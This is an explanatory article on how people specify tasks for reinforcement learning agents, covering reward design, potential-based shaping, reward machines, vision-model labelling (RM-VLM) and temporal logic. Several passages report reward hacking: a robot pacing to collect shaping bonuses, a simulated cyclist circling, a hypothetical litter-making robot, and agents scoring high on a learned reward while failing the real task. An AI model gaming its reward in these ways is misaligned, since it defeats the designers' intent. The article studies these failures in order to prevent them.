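# High-level human specifications in reinforcement learning: reward design, loss design and program induction

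## Rewards, policies and specifications in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. People usually think of a task as a goal, an order of steps, or something that must not happen, rather than as a number. A specification is a statement of this kind that determines whether a given run of behaviour did the task correctly.

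A person can give a learning agent a specification in two ways. One is to translate it into the reward or, more broadly, the loss, which is the quantity that a training algorithm minimises. The other is to require the agent's behaviour to be a program in a readable language, and to write part of the specification into that program. For example, a robot might have to collect a parcel at A, deliver it to B and never touch a wet floor. People can easily follow that instruction, but turning it into numbers takes some care.

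### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has five main parts:

- S, the set of states. For the robot, a state might be its position on a grid of floor tiles.
- A, the set of actions, here a step in one of four directions.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Wheels slip, so a step does not always end where it should.
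- R(s, a), the reward function, which gives a number for taking action a in state s. Some authors let it depend on the next state s′ too.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent does not know T and must learn it by acting.

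If the rewards along a run are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return, J(π). Discounting keeps this sum finite when a run has no end. It also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 means roughly 100.

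The discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two options. The first is a gamble that leads straight to the goal half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck for ever. The second leads to a waiting state from which the agent reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the gamble has an expected return of 49.5 and the certain route has about 8.9. The best policy under this reward is to gamble, although a person who asked only that the agent reach the goal would choose the certain route.

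### Two jobs for one number

Part of the appeal of rewards is that a designer need not know how to solve a problem. As Roy points out, being able to rate solutions is enough. The difficulty is that the same reward must both define the task and lead the agent towards a solution. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the phrase "bread crumbs" for the second function in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that hand-written rewards conflate the two functions.

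One can write a reward that only defines the task. The robot gets a fixed number of steps, then a reward of 1 if the whole run met the specification and 0 if it did not. The expected total reward is the probability of doing the task correctly, so the policy that maximises one maximises the other. Jothimurugan and colleagues use this construction to show that every specification with a fixed time limit has a faithful reward. But such rewards are sparse, and a robot that has never made a correct delivery has received 0 for everything it has tried, so it has nothing to learn from.

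So the designer adds more frequent rewards, say 10 for a delivery and −2 for each wet tile. Suppose the short way from A to B takes 10 steps and crosses a wet tile on the fifth, while the dry way takes 50. With γ = 0.99, the short way is worth about 7.2 and the dry way about 6.1, so the robot scores higher by crossing the wet tile, even though the designer wanted it never to touch a wet floor. A far larger penalty fixes this, but if the wheels sometimes slip, standing still may then score better than any attempt at delivery. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and co-authors on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

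### Why "first A, then B" needs memory

Some instructions cannot be expressed by any choice of reward values. Suppose the state consists only of the robot's position. The robot starts in the middle cell, M, of a three-cell corridor, with A on its left and B on its right, and the run ends when it enters B. Let x be the discounted reward of the two-step trip from M to A and back, and let y be the reward for stepping from M into B.

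Going straight to B is worth y, and going to A first is worth x + γ²y. The designer wants the robot to go to A first, which requires x > (1 − γ²)y. But once the robot is back at M, it is in the same state as at the start, so the same inequality makes another trip to A better than delivering the parcel. The best policy therefore shuttles between M and A forever. If the inequality is reversed, the best policy goes straight to B without the parcel. No values of x and y make going to A once and then to B the best behaviour.

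The correct reward for a step here depends on what has already happened, but R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. A policy based only on position also fails, because the agent must go left at M before the pick-up and right afterwards.

Abel and colleagues proved a more general result. They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs, and showed that each definition includes tasks that no reward on current states and actions can capture. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. Such cases were not rare in small environments with a handful of states. When the team drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies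 for each setting of these environments, nearly every setting had some sets that no such reward could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite, known environment, or reports that none exists.

The usual remedy for the parcel task is to enlarge the state with one bit that records whether the robot is carrying the parcel. M without the parcel and M with it are then different states, so the reward and the policy can treat them differently. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, did the same for an agent that had to pick up numbered flags in order. According to lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the state in that experiment included the flags collected so far.

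A reward that depends on the whole history of states and actions is called non-Markovian. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) traces the formal model to work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. Learning from an arbitrary function of the history is impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a practical method has to choose a few facts to remember. Reward machines, small automata that track the stage a task has reached, are one systematic way to do this. *Reward Machines* (2020) shows that the reward becomes Markovian again once the machine's state is added to the environment's. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "always", is one way to write the original instruction.

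### A bonus the robot collects for ever

Suppose the robot has its extra bit and stands five steps from B with the parcel. Delivering the parcel earns a reward of 10. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step toward B and nothing for a step away.

With γ = 0.99, walking to B earns five bonuses and the delivery reward, for a discounted return of about 14.5. Stepping forward and back forever earns a bonus every second step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50.3, so the best policy is to keep pacing and never deliver.

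This has happened in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen reproduces, they report that the cyclist rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward as written while failing the intended task. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeats a textbook case in which a robot earns reward for picking up litter and could earn more by making litter to pick up. Roy cites work suggesting that reward hacking gets worse as learners become more capable, plausibly because a better optimiser is also better at finding loopholes.

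### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues found a form of it that cannot create a loop worth exploiting. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with higher numbers for states that look closer to success. Then add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the quantity

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

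To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term is zero if the potential is zero wherever a run can end. On an infinite path, it tends to zero provided Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the version for random starting states, in which every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting state. Near-optimal policies stay near-optimal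 for the same reason.

For the pacing robot, Φ can be minus the number of steps left to B, which is −5 at the start and 0 at B. A step forward from the start earns 1.04 and the step back loses 0.95. After discounting, a round trip earns about 0.1, and pacing forever earns 5 in total. Walking straight to B also earns exactly 5 in shaping rewards, plus about 9.6 for the delivery. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a common misstatement on this point by explaining that a loop may earn some shaping reward but cannot earn more than the alternatives do.

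The condition on final states matters because, if a run could also end on a wet tile with its own potential, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) would depend on where and when the run ended, and therefore on the policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any change not of this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, and the designer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out.

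The theorem leaves open whether shaping helps. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the speed of learning can vary with the choice of potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why. Many algorithms estimate the expected return from each action in each state. Shaping with Φ produces the same updates as starting those estimates at Φ with no added reward. A potential is thus a first guess about which states are good, and a poor guess takes time to correct. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tries to automate the guess with a model that processes both images and text.

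The guarantee also covers only the shaping term. Adding that term preserves whatever policy was best under the original reward, so if the original reward increases with the amount of litter collected, the best policy still makes litter in order to collect it.

### Specifications in the form of the policy

In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and a person can influence it only through training. A programmatic policy is a readable program, so a person can also influence it by changing the code directly.

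The first choice is the domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. For the robot, it might contain two tests, "carrying the parcel" and "the tile ahead is wet", a few moves, and "if … else". No learning algorithm can produce behaviour, good or bad, that the language cannot express.

A person can go further and write a sketch, a partial program with blanks for an algorithm to fill:

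```
if tile_ahead_is_wet:   [blank 1]
else if carrying:       step towards [blank 2]
else:                   step towards [blank 3]
```

Blank 1 can be one of four moves (wait, step left, step right, step back), and the other two can each be A or B, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 programs. The order of the errand now depends on two blanks, and the "carrying" test provides the memory that position alone did not.

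Filling in the blanks is program induction, which means finding a program from evidence about what it should do. The evidence may be examples of the right move in particular situations, recordings of a person doing the task, or the reward from trial runs. With sixteen candidates, an algorithm can run them all in simulation and keep the best. Realistic languages allow far too many programs to run them all, so the search becomes the hard part.

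The rule about wet floors works differently at the two points of entry. As a penalty in the training signal, it has no effect until the robot has touched water and lost reward, and afterwards it is weighed against every other reward. As the first line of the sketch, it stops every candidate program from walking straight ahead onto a wet tile, even before learning begins. But if the tiles to the left and right are also wet and only a longer detour is dry, each of the sixteen programs either steps into water or never arrives. A person has to notice this and write a better sketch, whereas a neural network with a suitable reward might find the detour unaided. Both approaches require the robot to detect water. If the sensor misses a puddle, the robot receives no penalty and the first line of the program never runs.

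## Tasks written as reward machines

A reward machine tracks which stage a task has reached and gives out rewards along the way. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and co-authors introduced the idea in 2018, and *Reward Machines*, whose journal version appeared in 2022, is their fullest account of it. They start from the observation that rewards do not occur in the world by themselves, so someone has to program them. If that program has stages, a learning algorithm can exploit them, provided it has access to more than the rewards the program outputs.

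### The parcel errand, state by state

The designer first chooses a set P of propositions. For the parcel robot, three are enough: "at A", "at B" and "wet". A labelling function L takes one step of experience, made up of the state s, the action a and the next state s′, and returns the set of propositions that are now true. The machine itself has four parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states, one of which, u₀, is the starting state.
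- F, a set of terminal states, which end the run.
- δᵤ(u, σ), the transition function, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the set σ of true propositions.
- δᵣ(u), the state-reward function, which gives the reward function that applies while the machine is in state u.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ assigns a fixed number to each transition, which is enough for the parcel errand. The machine is in u₀ until the robot collects the parcel and in u₁ while the robot carries it.

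| Machine state | Propositions | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | wet | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | at A and not wet | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | wet | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | at B and not wet | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Reaching B without the parcel changes nothing, because "at B" has no effect in u₀.

If the run ends when the robot touches water, the short cut is no longer attractive. With the parcel already in hand and γ at 0.99, the dry route of 50 steps is worth about 0.61 and the short way across the wet tile is worth 0. Standing still is also worth 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer it to an attempt, whereas it might under a huge penalty for touching water. But "never" is still not absolute. If a third route takes ten steps beside the puddle, with one chance in ten of slipping in, it is worth about 0.82 and the robot takes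 it. The reward machine defines success, but discounting reduces the value of reaching it later, enough in this case to make the faster route worth the risk.

### Why the pair of states is enough

Suppose the robot is in state s and the machine is in state u. The robot takes action a and lands in s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The labelling function turns (s, a, s′) into a set of propositions σ, and the machine moves to δᵤ(u, σ). The probability of reaching the pair (s′, u′) is therefore T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, σ), and 0 otherwise. The reward also depends only on u and the step just taken.

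This calculation uses nothing from before the current pair (s, u), so the pairs are the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, and any standard algorithm can learn a policy π(a | s, u). In the three-cell corridor, the machine state replaces the extra bit that recorded whether the robot was carrying the parcel.

However, a reward machine has finite memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it can separate histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, which include loops, conditions and steps in any order. For example, a machine can use one state per parcel to check that the robot has delivered three parcels, but it cannot check that the robot has delivered as many parcels as it collected if the number collected is unlimited.

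### Reusing experience and dividing the task

The baseline is Q-learning on the pairs (s, u). It keeps a table of estimated returns for each combination of s, u and a. After each step, it moves the relevant entry towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works, but it does not use what the designer wrote down about the stages.

Suppose the robot wanders into B before it has found the parcel. The baseline learns only that this step gave no reward. If the robot had been carrying the parcel, the same step would have given a reward of 1 and ended the run. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) uses the reward machine to calculate such outcomes for every machine state after every step, and adds them all to the training data. By the time the robot finds the parcel, it has already learned something about how to get to B.

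CRM needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. When the estimates are stored in a table, CRM still converges to an optimal policy, because each invented experience has the same probability as a real one would have had. The 2018 version, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), kept separate estimates for each machine state. The two methods are identical with tables, but with neural networks QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that also receives the machine state as input.

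A second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), trains one sub-policy for each transition. For the parcel robot, one sub-policy learns to move the reward machine from u₀ to u₁, and another learns to move it from u₁ to "delivered". Each receives a bonus for its own transition and can be penalized for triggering a different one. A higher-level policy chooses among the sub-policies available in the current machine state.

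This division speeds up learning but can lead to a worse route. If two depots held parcels, the first sub-policy would go to the nearer one, even when the other was on the way to B, because its reward does not depend on what happens after the pick-up.

### Shaping from values computed on the machine

The third method computes a shaping potential from the machine alone. It treats the machine as a tiny decision problem in which the agent can simply choose which propositions become true, and works out the best return from each state. For the parcel machine with γ = 0.9:

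- From u₁, one transition earns the reward of 1, so v(u₁) = 1.
- From u₀, the same reward is one transition further off, so v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Terminal states have a value of 0.

Toro Icarte and colleagues set the potential to minus this value, Φ(u) = −v(u), and add γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to each reward. A step that keeps the machine in u₀ then gives −0.81 + 0.9 = 0.09. Collecting the parcel gives −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, and each later step with the parcel gives −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. Delivery gives its own reward of 1 plus another 1 from shaping. The slightly higher reward in u₁ is meant to encourage the agent to progress.

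Shaping adds 0.9 to the discounted return from u₀ whether the agent steps into water, wanders in u₀ forever (0.09 + 0.081 + …) or makes a successful delivery. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, as the shaping theorem guarantees, even though a reward for stepping into water looks alarming. The designer cannot remove that reward by giving "failed" a potential of its own, because the theorem holds only if all terminal states have the same potential.

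### The original experiments

These experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used the standard learners of the time as baselines. The first used an office grid where an agent fetched coffee and mail and patrolled four locations without breaking decorations. Over 60 runs on four tasks, CRM quickly reached optimal behaviour and clearly outperformed Q-learning on pairs of environment state and machine state. HRM improved faster at first but then got stuck at suboptimal policies. The gap with Q-learning grew in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards were too rare for plain Q-learning to work.

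Experiments in a continuous world of moving coloured balls replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the same returns. CRM again found the best policies. Shaping, which had helped Q-learning and CRM in the grids, made every method worse here when one network learned all ten tasks.

The most informative results come from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. In one task, the runner had 1,000 time steps and received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. By the end of training, it completed about 9 laps with CRM and about 6 with HRM. HRM's sub-policies ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot, while CRM's policy slowed down beforehand. The baseline DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, still performed no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

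The team designed a second task to be hard for CRM. The runner had to pass a line of markers and received a reward only at the last one. Imagining the machine in another state rarely produced a reward, so the extra data contained little new information. HRM reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM took about 120 in some runs and was unreliable. This is good evidence that the benefit depends on whether experience from one stage is useful in another. Both methods also need more computation per step, since CRM makes one update for each machine state and HRM makes one for each transition.

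### Two inputs that people had to supply

A person still had to design the automaton and build the labelling function. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues made the automaton easier to specify by translating other formal languages, including temporal logic, into reward machines. The programmer still had to choose the vocabulary and, where necessary, construct the labelling function. In a grid world, this function can check the agent's coordinates with a line of code, but for a robot with a camera, deciding whether a drawer is open is itself a hard problem.

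Language models offered a way to automate both jobs. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a written task description and a picture of the environment. The model wrote the machine, the labelling functions as Python code, and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model critiqued the draft over several rounds, and a person could intervene. Systems such as Eureka also use a language model to write reward code, but ARM-FM's output represents the stages of the task explicitly.

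ARM-FM also converts each instruction into a vector and feeds it to the policy along with the observation. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar vectors, so what the agent learns for one carries over to the other. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that recombined their steps, without further training.

On three hard key-and-door puzzles, a deep Q-network with the generated reward machine earned nearly perfect reward. The same network made no progress without the machine, either alone or with a curiosity bonus, and neither did a language model acting directly. In a Minecraft-like world where the only built-in reward was for mining a diamond, the generated machine added rewards for collecting the wood, stone and iron needed first, and the agent learned the whole sequence. Creus Castanver and colleagues averaged their results over only three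 random seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between solving a task and making no progress.

Their record of human corrections is at least as useful. Of seven groups of tasks, three needed help:

- In one key puzzle, the machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up.
- In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
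- In the robot-arm tasks, the stages were right but the numbers were not. The arm could settle for gripping an object without moving it to its destination, and a person had to rescale the rewards.

The third correction is ordinary reward design, which was still needed even though the automaton was correct. The repaired key puzzle gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key and a penalty of 0.1 for dropping it. With γ = 0.99, repeating both forever yields a discounted return of about 0.05, less than picking up the key once and keeping it, so the agent has no incentive to loop.

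Parac and Ardon (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that ARM-FM's labelling functions rely on the environment's source code. These functions can read a door's status from a variable in a simulator, but a camera image has no such variable.

### Learning the labels from examples

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do the labelling, using recordings of behaviour in which every moment was marked with the correct truth values. The agent then practised new tasks without outside reward. At each step, it applied the network to its observation, updated the reward machine's state and received the machine's reward.

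The GeoGrid data consisted of 5,000 recordings of random movement on an 8 × 8 grid with coloured circles and triangles. The robot data consisted of 350 recordings of a simulated arm, steered by hand, in a scene with two drawers and three boxes. None of the robot recordings involved deliberate handling of more than one box. In both cases, a hand-written function supplied the labels in place of human annotators.

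Rewards on machine transitions are too rare for the arm to learn from, because random movements almost never open a drawer. The agent therefore also learns to estimate how close it is to making each proposition true and how close it is to making it false. The five propositions in GeoGrid need ten such estimates. Simple rules combine these into an estimate for any condition, taking the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and". This avoids learning a separate estimate for each of the 2³², or about 4.3 billion, logically distinct conditions that five propositions allow.

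The rule for "and" can give too high a value. If a red object and a green object are both one step away, the estimate for "on red and on green" implies that the goal is close, although no cell satisfies both. Li and colleagues show that the rule for "and" never gives too low a value and the rule for "or" never gives too high a one. They used the combined estimates only as a shaping potential, so in theory errors can do no more than slow learning. In practice, they left the discount factor out of the shaping term because the agent learned much better without it, although this gave up some of the theoretical protection.

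On GeoGrid, the agents scored between 0.94 and 1 on the three tasks where the maximum score was 1. On a fourth task, which rewarded repeated circuits, they averaged 5.36 circuits, while the best recording contained 3. The arm learned to lift the red, blue and green boxes in order, although no recording showed this. Without the estimates of closeness, the arm earned no reward on any task.

For comparison, the team trained a network on the same recordings to predict each task's overall reward directly, without a reward machine. On the arm tasks, agents trained with this network reached high predicted rewards but almost no real ones, which is reward hacking against a learned reward. A labelling network can fail in the same way if it gives wrong answers in states that the agent can seek out. With a reward machine, however, the network only has to predict a few propositions, which a person can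 check one by one.

### RM-VLM: labels from a general-purpose vision model

Labelling recordings is still manual work. RM-VLM hands most of it to a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. A language model first proposes one set of propositions for all the tasks in an environment. It then writes small reward machines for the independent parts of each task, and the system combines them. The vision-language model labels recorded images by answering one question at a time, such as whether the drawer is open. For each question, it is given one example image where the answer is yes and one where it is no.

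Some of its answers are wrong, and the rest of the method is designed to cope with that.

#### A belief in place of a single machine state

RM-VLM keeps a probability for each machine state, called the belief. Let b(u) be the current belief and ℓ the label that the vision model returns. The new belief in each state u′ is proportional to

Σᵤ b(u) · C(u, u′, ℓ),

where C(u, u′, ℓ) is the probability of moving from u to u′ and seeing label ℓ. To compute C, the method considers every set of propositions that would cause that move. It multiplies how likely each set is in state u by how likely the vision model is to return ℓ when that set is true.

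A small parcel example shows the effect. The machine has two states, "empty" and "loaded", and the proposition is "the parcel is on the robot". Collecting the parcel gives a reward of 1, and dropping it gives −1. In either state, the next image has a 2% chance of showing a change. The vision model reports a parcel 90% of the time when one is loaded and 5% of the time when none is. The robot is known to be empty at the start.

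Now the model wrongly reports a parcel. Two explanations compete:

- The robot is still empty and the label is false: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049.
- The robot has just collected the parcel and the label is right: 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018.

Dividing by their sum gives a 73% belief in "empty" and 27% in "loaded". In the next image, the model correctly reports no parcel:

- Empty: 0.73 × 0.98 × 0.95 for staying empty, plus 0.27 × 0.02 × 0.95 for a parcel just dropped, or about 0.686.
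- Loaded: 0.27 × 0.98 × 0.10 for a parcel the model missed, plus 0.73 × 0.02 × 0.10 for one just collected, or about 0.028.

The belief in "loaded" falls to about 4%. A tracker that treated every label as correct would have moved to "loaded" at the first wrong label, and would have recorded a success if the task had ended there.

The recovery depends on the parcel staying visible. An event that lasts one moment, such as stepping on a red circle, cannot be observed again. For such events, Parac and Ardon use known relations between propositions. Every object in GeoGrid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is suspect. In their example, such a report leaves 94% of the belief in the starting state, whereas "red" and "circle" together move 84% to the final state.

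#### Reward as a change in expected earnings

With an uncertain machine state, the reward is uncertain too. For each machine state u, RM-VLM estimates α(u), the total reward the machine would have paid so far if it were now in u. The reward for a step is the change in the average of these totals:

rₜ = Σᵤ bₜ(u) αₜ(u) − Σᵤ bₜ₋₁(u) αₜ₋₁(u).

In the example, α is 0 for "empty" and 1 for "loaded", so the average equals the belief in "loaded". The false report adds 0.27 to the reward, and the next image subtracts 0.23. When the belief is certain, the formula reduces to the machine's normal reward.

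#### A denser signal between transitions

The last component rewards progress towards the next transition. As in Ground-Compose-Reinforce, RM-VLM computes a value for each machine state, but with a smaller discount factor, since one transition can take many steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per transition, the original parcel machine has values of 0.9 in u₁ and 0.81 in u₀. The vision model then scores how close the robot is to A in each image, from 0 to 1. RM-VLM shuffles the images first so that the model doesn't score later ones higher just because they come later.

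If the estimate is 0.5 and the ordinary discount factor is 0.99, the combined value is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.85. These values serve as a shaping potential with a positive sign. The agent now receives a small reward for approaching A and a penalty of about 0.8 for stepping into water, whereas the 2022 scheme gave it a reward of 0.9 for stepping into water.

#### Success rates and labelling errors

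Parac and Ardon ran tests in three domains: GeoGrid; OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube; and MiniWorld-Pickup, a first-person 3D room with boxes and balls. The agents learned only from fixed recordings. The baselines had no reward machine. One imitated the recordings, and two used the vision model to judge the whole task. The table gives mean success over five runs, without the estimates of closeness.

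| Domain and task | Best baseline | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three objects in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: the same, repeated* | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: six objects, partly ordered | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GeoGrid: in order, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Arm: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Arm: close both and lock them | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
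| Arm: cube into drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Arm: cube into drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3D room: three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3D room: six objects, partly ordered | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3D room: three balls, avoiding boxes | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3D room: ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

*Completed circuits as a share of the number reached with true labels.

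RM-VLM beats the baselines by a large margin, but the comparison favours it because its policies in these runs used expert-written reward machines, propositions and prior probabilities, while the vision-model baselines received only a one-sentence task description. The results show that a vision model can serve as the labelling function, but the runs did not test the full process of turning a sentence into a policy.

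The last two columns show the harm done by wrong labels alone, which is negligible in eleven of the twelve tasks. The exception requires the model to recognise a closed drawer and window. The model was right about whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images, less than the 64% it would have got by always answering "no". A different learning algorithm raised success on that task from 0.53 to 0.92 with the same labels, but it did worse on the two cube tasks.

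The belief matters most where labels are poor. When the team trusted every label and used simpler machines, success at opening the drawer and window fell from 0.98 to 0.59. The team also flipped correct GeoGrid labels at random. A run of 50 images with five propositions contains 250 labels, so a 2% error rate means about five mistakes. On the six-object task, that rate corrupted the tracked machine state in 46% of runs. Success was 0.55 with naive tracking and 0.79 with the belief. At a 5% error rate, success fell to 0.16 and 0.52, respectively.

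Computing the belief requires a reasonable estimate of how often the vision model errs, which still takes a small set of labelled recordings. Assuming half the true error rate did no harm. Assuming twice the true rate did little harm at 2%, but at 5% it reduced success to zero because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

The added estimates of closeness made little difference to final success. In separate tests on GeoGrid, they sometimes sped up early learning, but the rule for "and" again overstated progress on the two tasks with ordering or safety conditions.

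#### How often the generated machines were wrong

Parac and Ardon tested the writing of reward machines separately, with ten attempts at each of the twelve tasks. Gemma-4-31B, the openly available model they used for both language and vision, produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. When it used the experts' propositions, all 120 were correct. Asking for one large machine instead of several small ones worked much less well, and failed in every attempt on three of the four arm tasks, where the steps can come in several orders.

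Li and colleagues had run a similar test on the four GeoGrid tasks with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o failed all five attempts at the six-object task, whose reward machine has ten states and 18 transitions, getting one transition wrong each time. The reasoning model o3 made no errors on any of the four tasks.

Part of this success depends on what people put in the prompt. RM-VLM's prompts include facts such as that the drawer must be unlocked before it can open and that the cube stays inside when it closes. Writing such facts in English is easier than drawing an automaton, but someone still has to know them and notice when one is missing. Software can easily reject a malformed machine, but a well-formed machine with a wrong transition, like those GPT-4o wrote, would train an agent on a slightly different task without any error message.

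## Tasks written in temporal logic

A formula in temporal logic defines which runs count as correct, without the numerical rewards that someone has to choose for a reward machine. Software can translate the formula into an automaton much like the one that tracked the parcel. The most common version of temporal logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs.

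Most learning algorithms, however, maximise discounted rewards. For tasks without a time limit, researchers have proved that no discounted reward can replace some very simple formulas, and that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of training. Tasks with a deadline avoid both problems.

### The parcel errand as a formula

A formula combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators that refer to time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain the main ones:

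- ○p, "next p": p is true at the next step.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that.

Putting one operator inside another expresses an order. "Collect the parcel, then deliver it" becomes ◇(at A ∧ ◇ at B), which means that at some point the robot is at A, and from then on it is at some point at B. The full errand is

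◇(at A ∧ ◇ at B) ∧ □¬wet.

This is slightly stricter than the reward machine, which stopped at delivery. Here the robot must stay dry for ever afterwards too. A designer who cares about water only up to the delivery needs "until":

¬wet U (at A ∧ ¬wet ∧ (¬wet U (at B ∧ ¬wet))).

The order of the operators also matters. When an agent has to swing a pendulum upright, ◇□up means that the pendulum eventually goes up and stays there, while □◇up means only that it keeps coming back up.

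### Running the automaton alongside the environment

The automaton for the errand has the same four states as the parcel reward machine (empty, carrying, delivered and failed) but no rewards. The run also continues after delivery, so the automaton still moves to "failed" if the robot gets wet later.

Runs are infinite, so the automaton needs a rule for which ones are correct. A common rule is the Büchi condition, which marks some states as accepting and accepts every run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here only "delivered" is accepting, so the accepted runs are those in which the robot delivers the parcel and never touches water. The same condition works for tasks that never finish, such as one Manganaris and colleagues describe, in which an office robot must visit two offices again and again, □◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂. The automaton for this task records a visit to the first office,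 then one to the second, then passes through an accepting state and starts over.

As with reward machines, the agent learns a policy on pairs of environment state and automaton state. The objective is different, though. For a formula φ, the agent should maximise

J_φ(π) = the probability that a run under policy π satisfies φ.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows how satisfying a temporal logic formula differs from adding up penalties. In its example, an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state. One action always takes the agent through a bad state for one step, then to the goal. The other avoids bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1 − p, but leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever with probability p. Only the second action can satisfy the formula, so it is the right choice for every p below 1.

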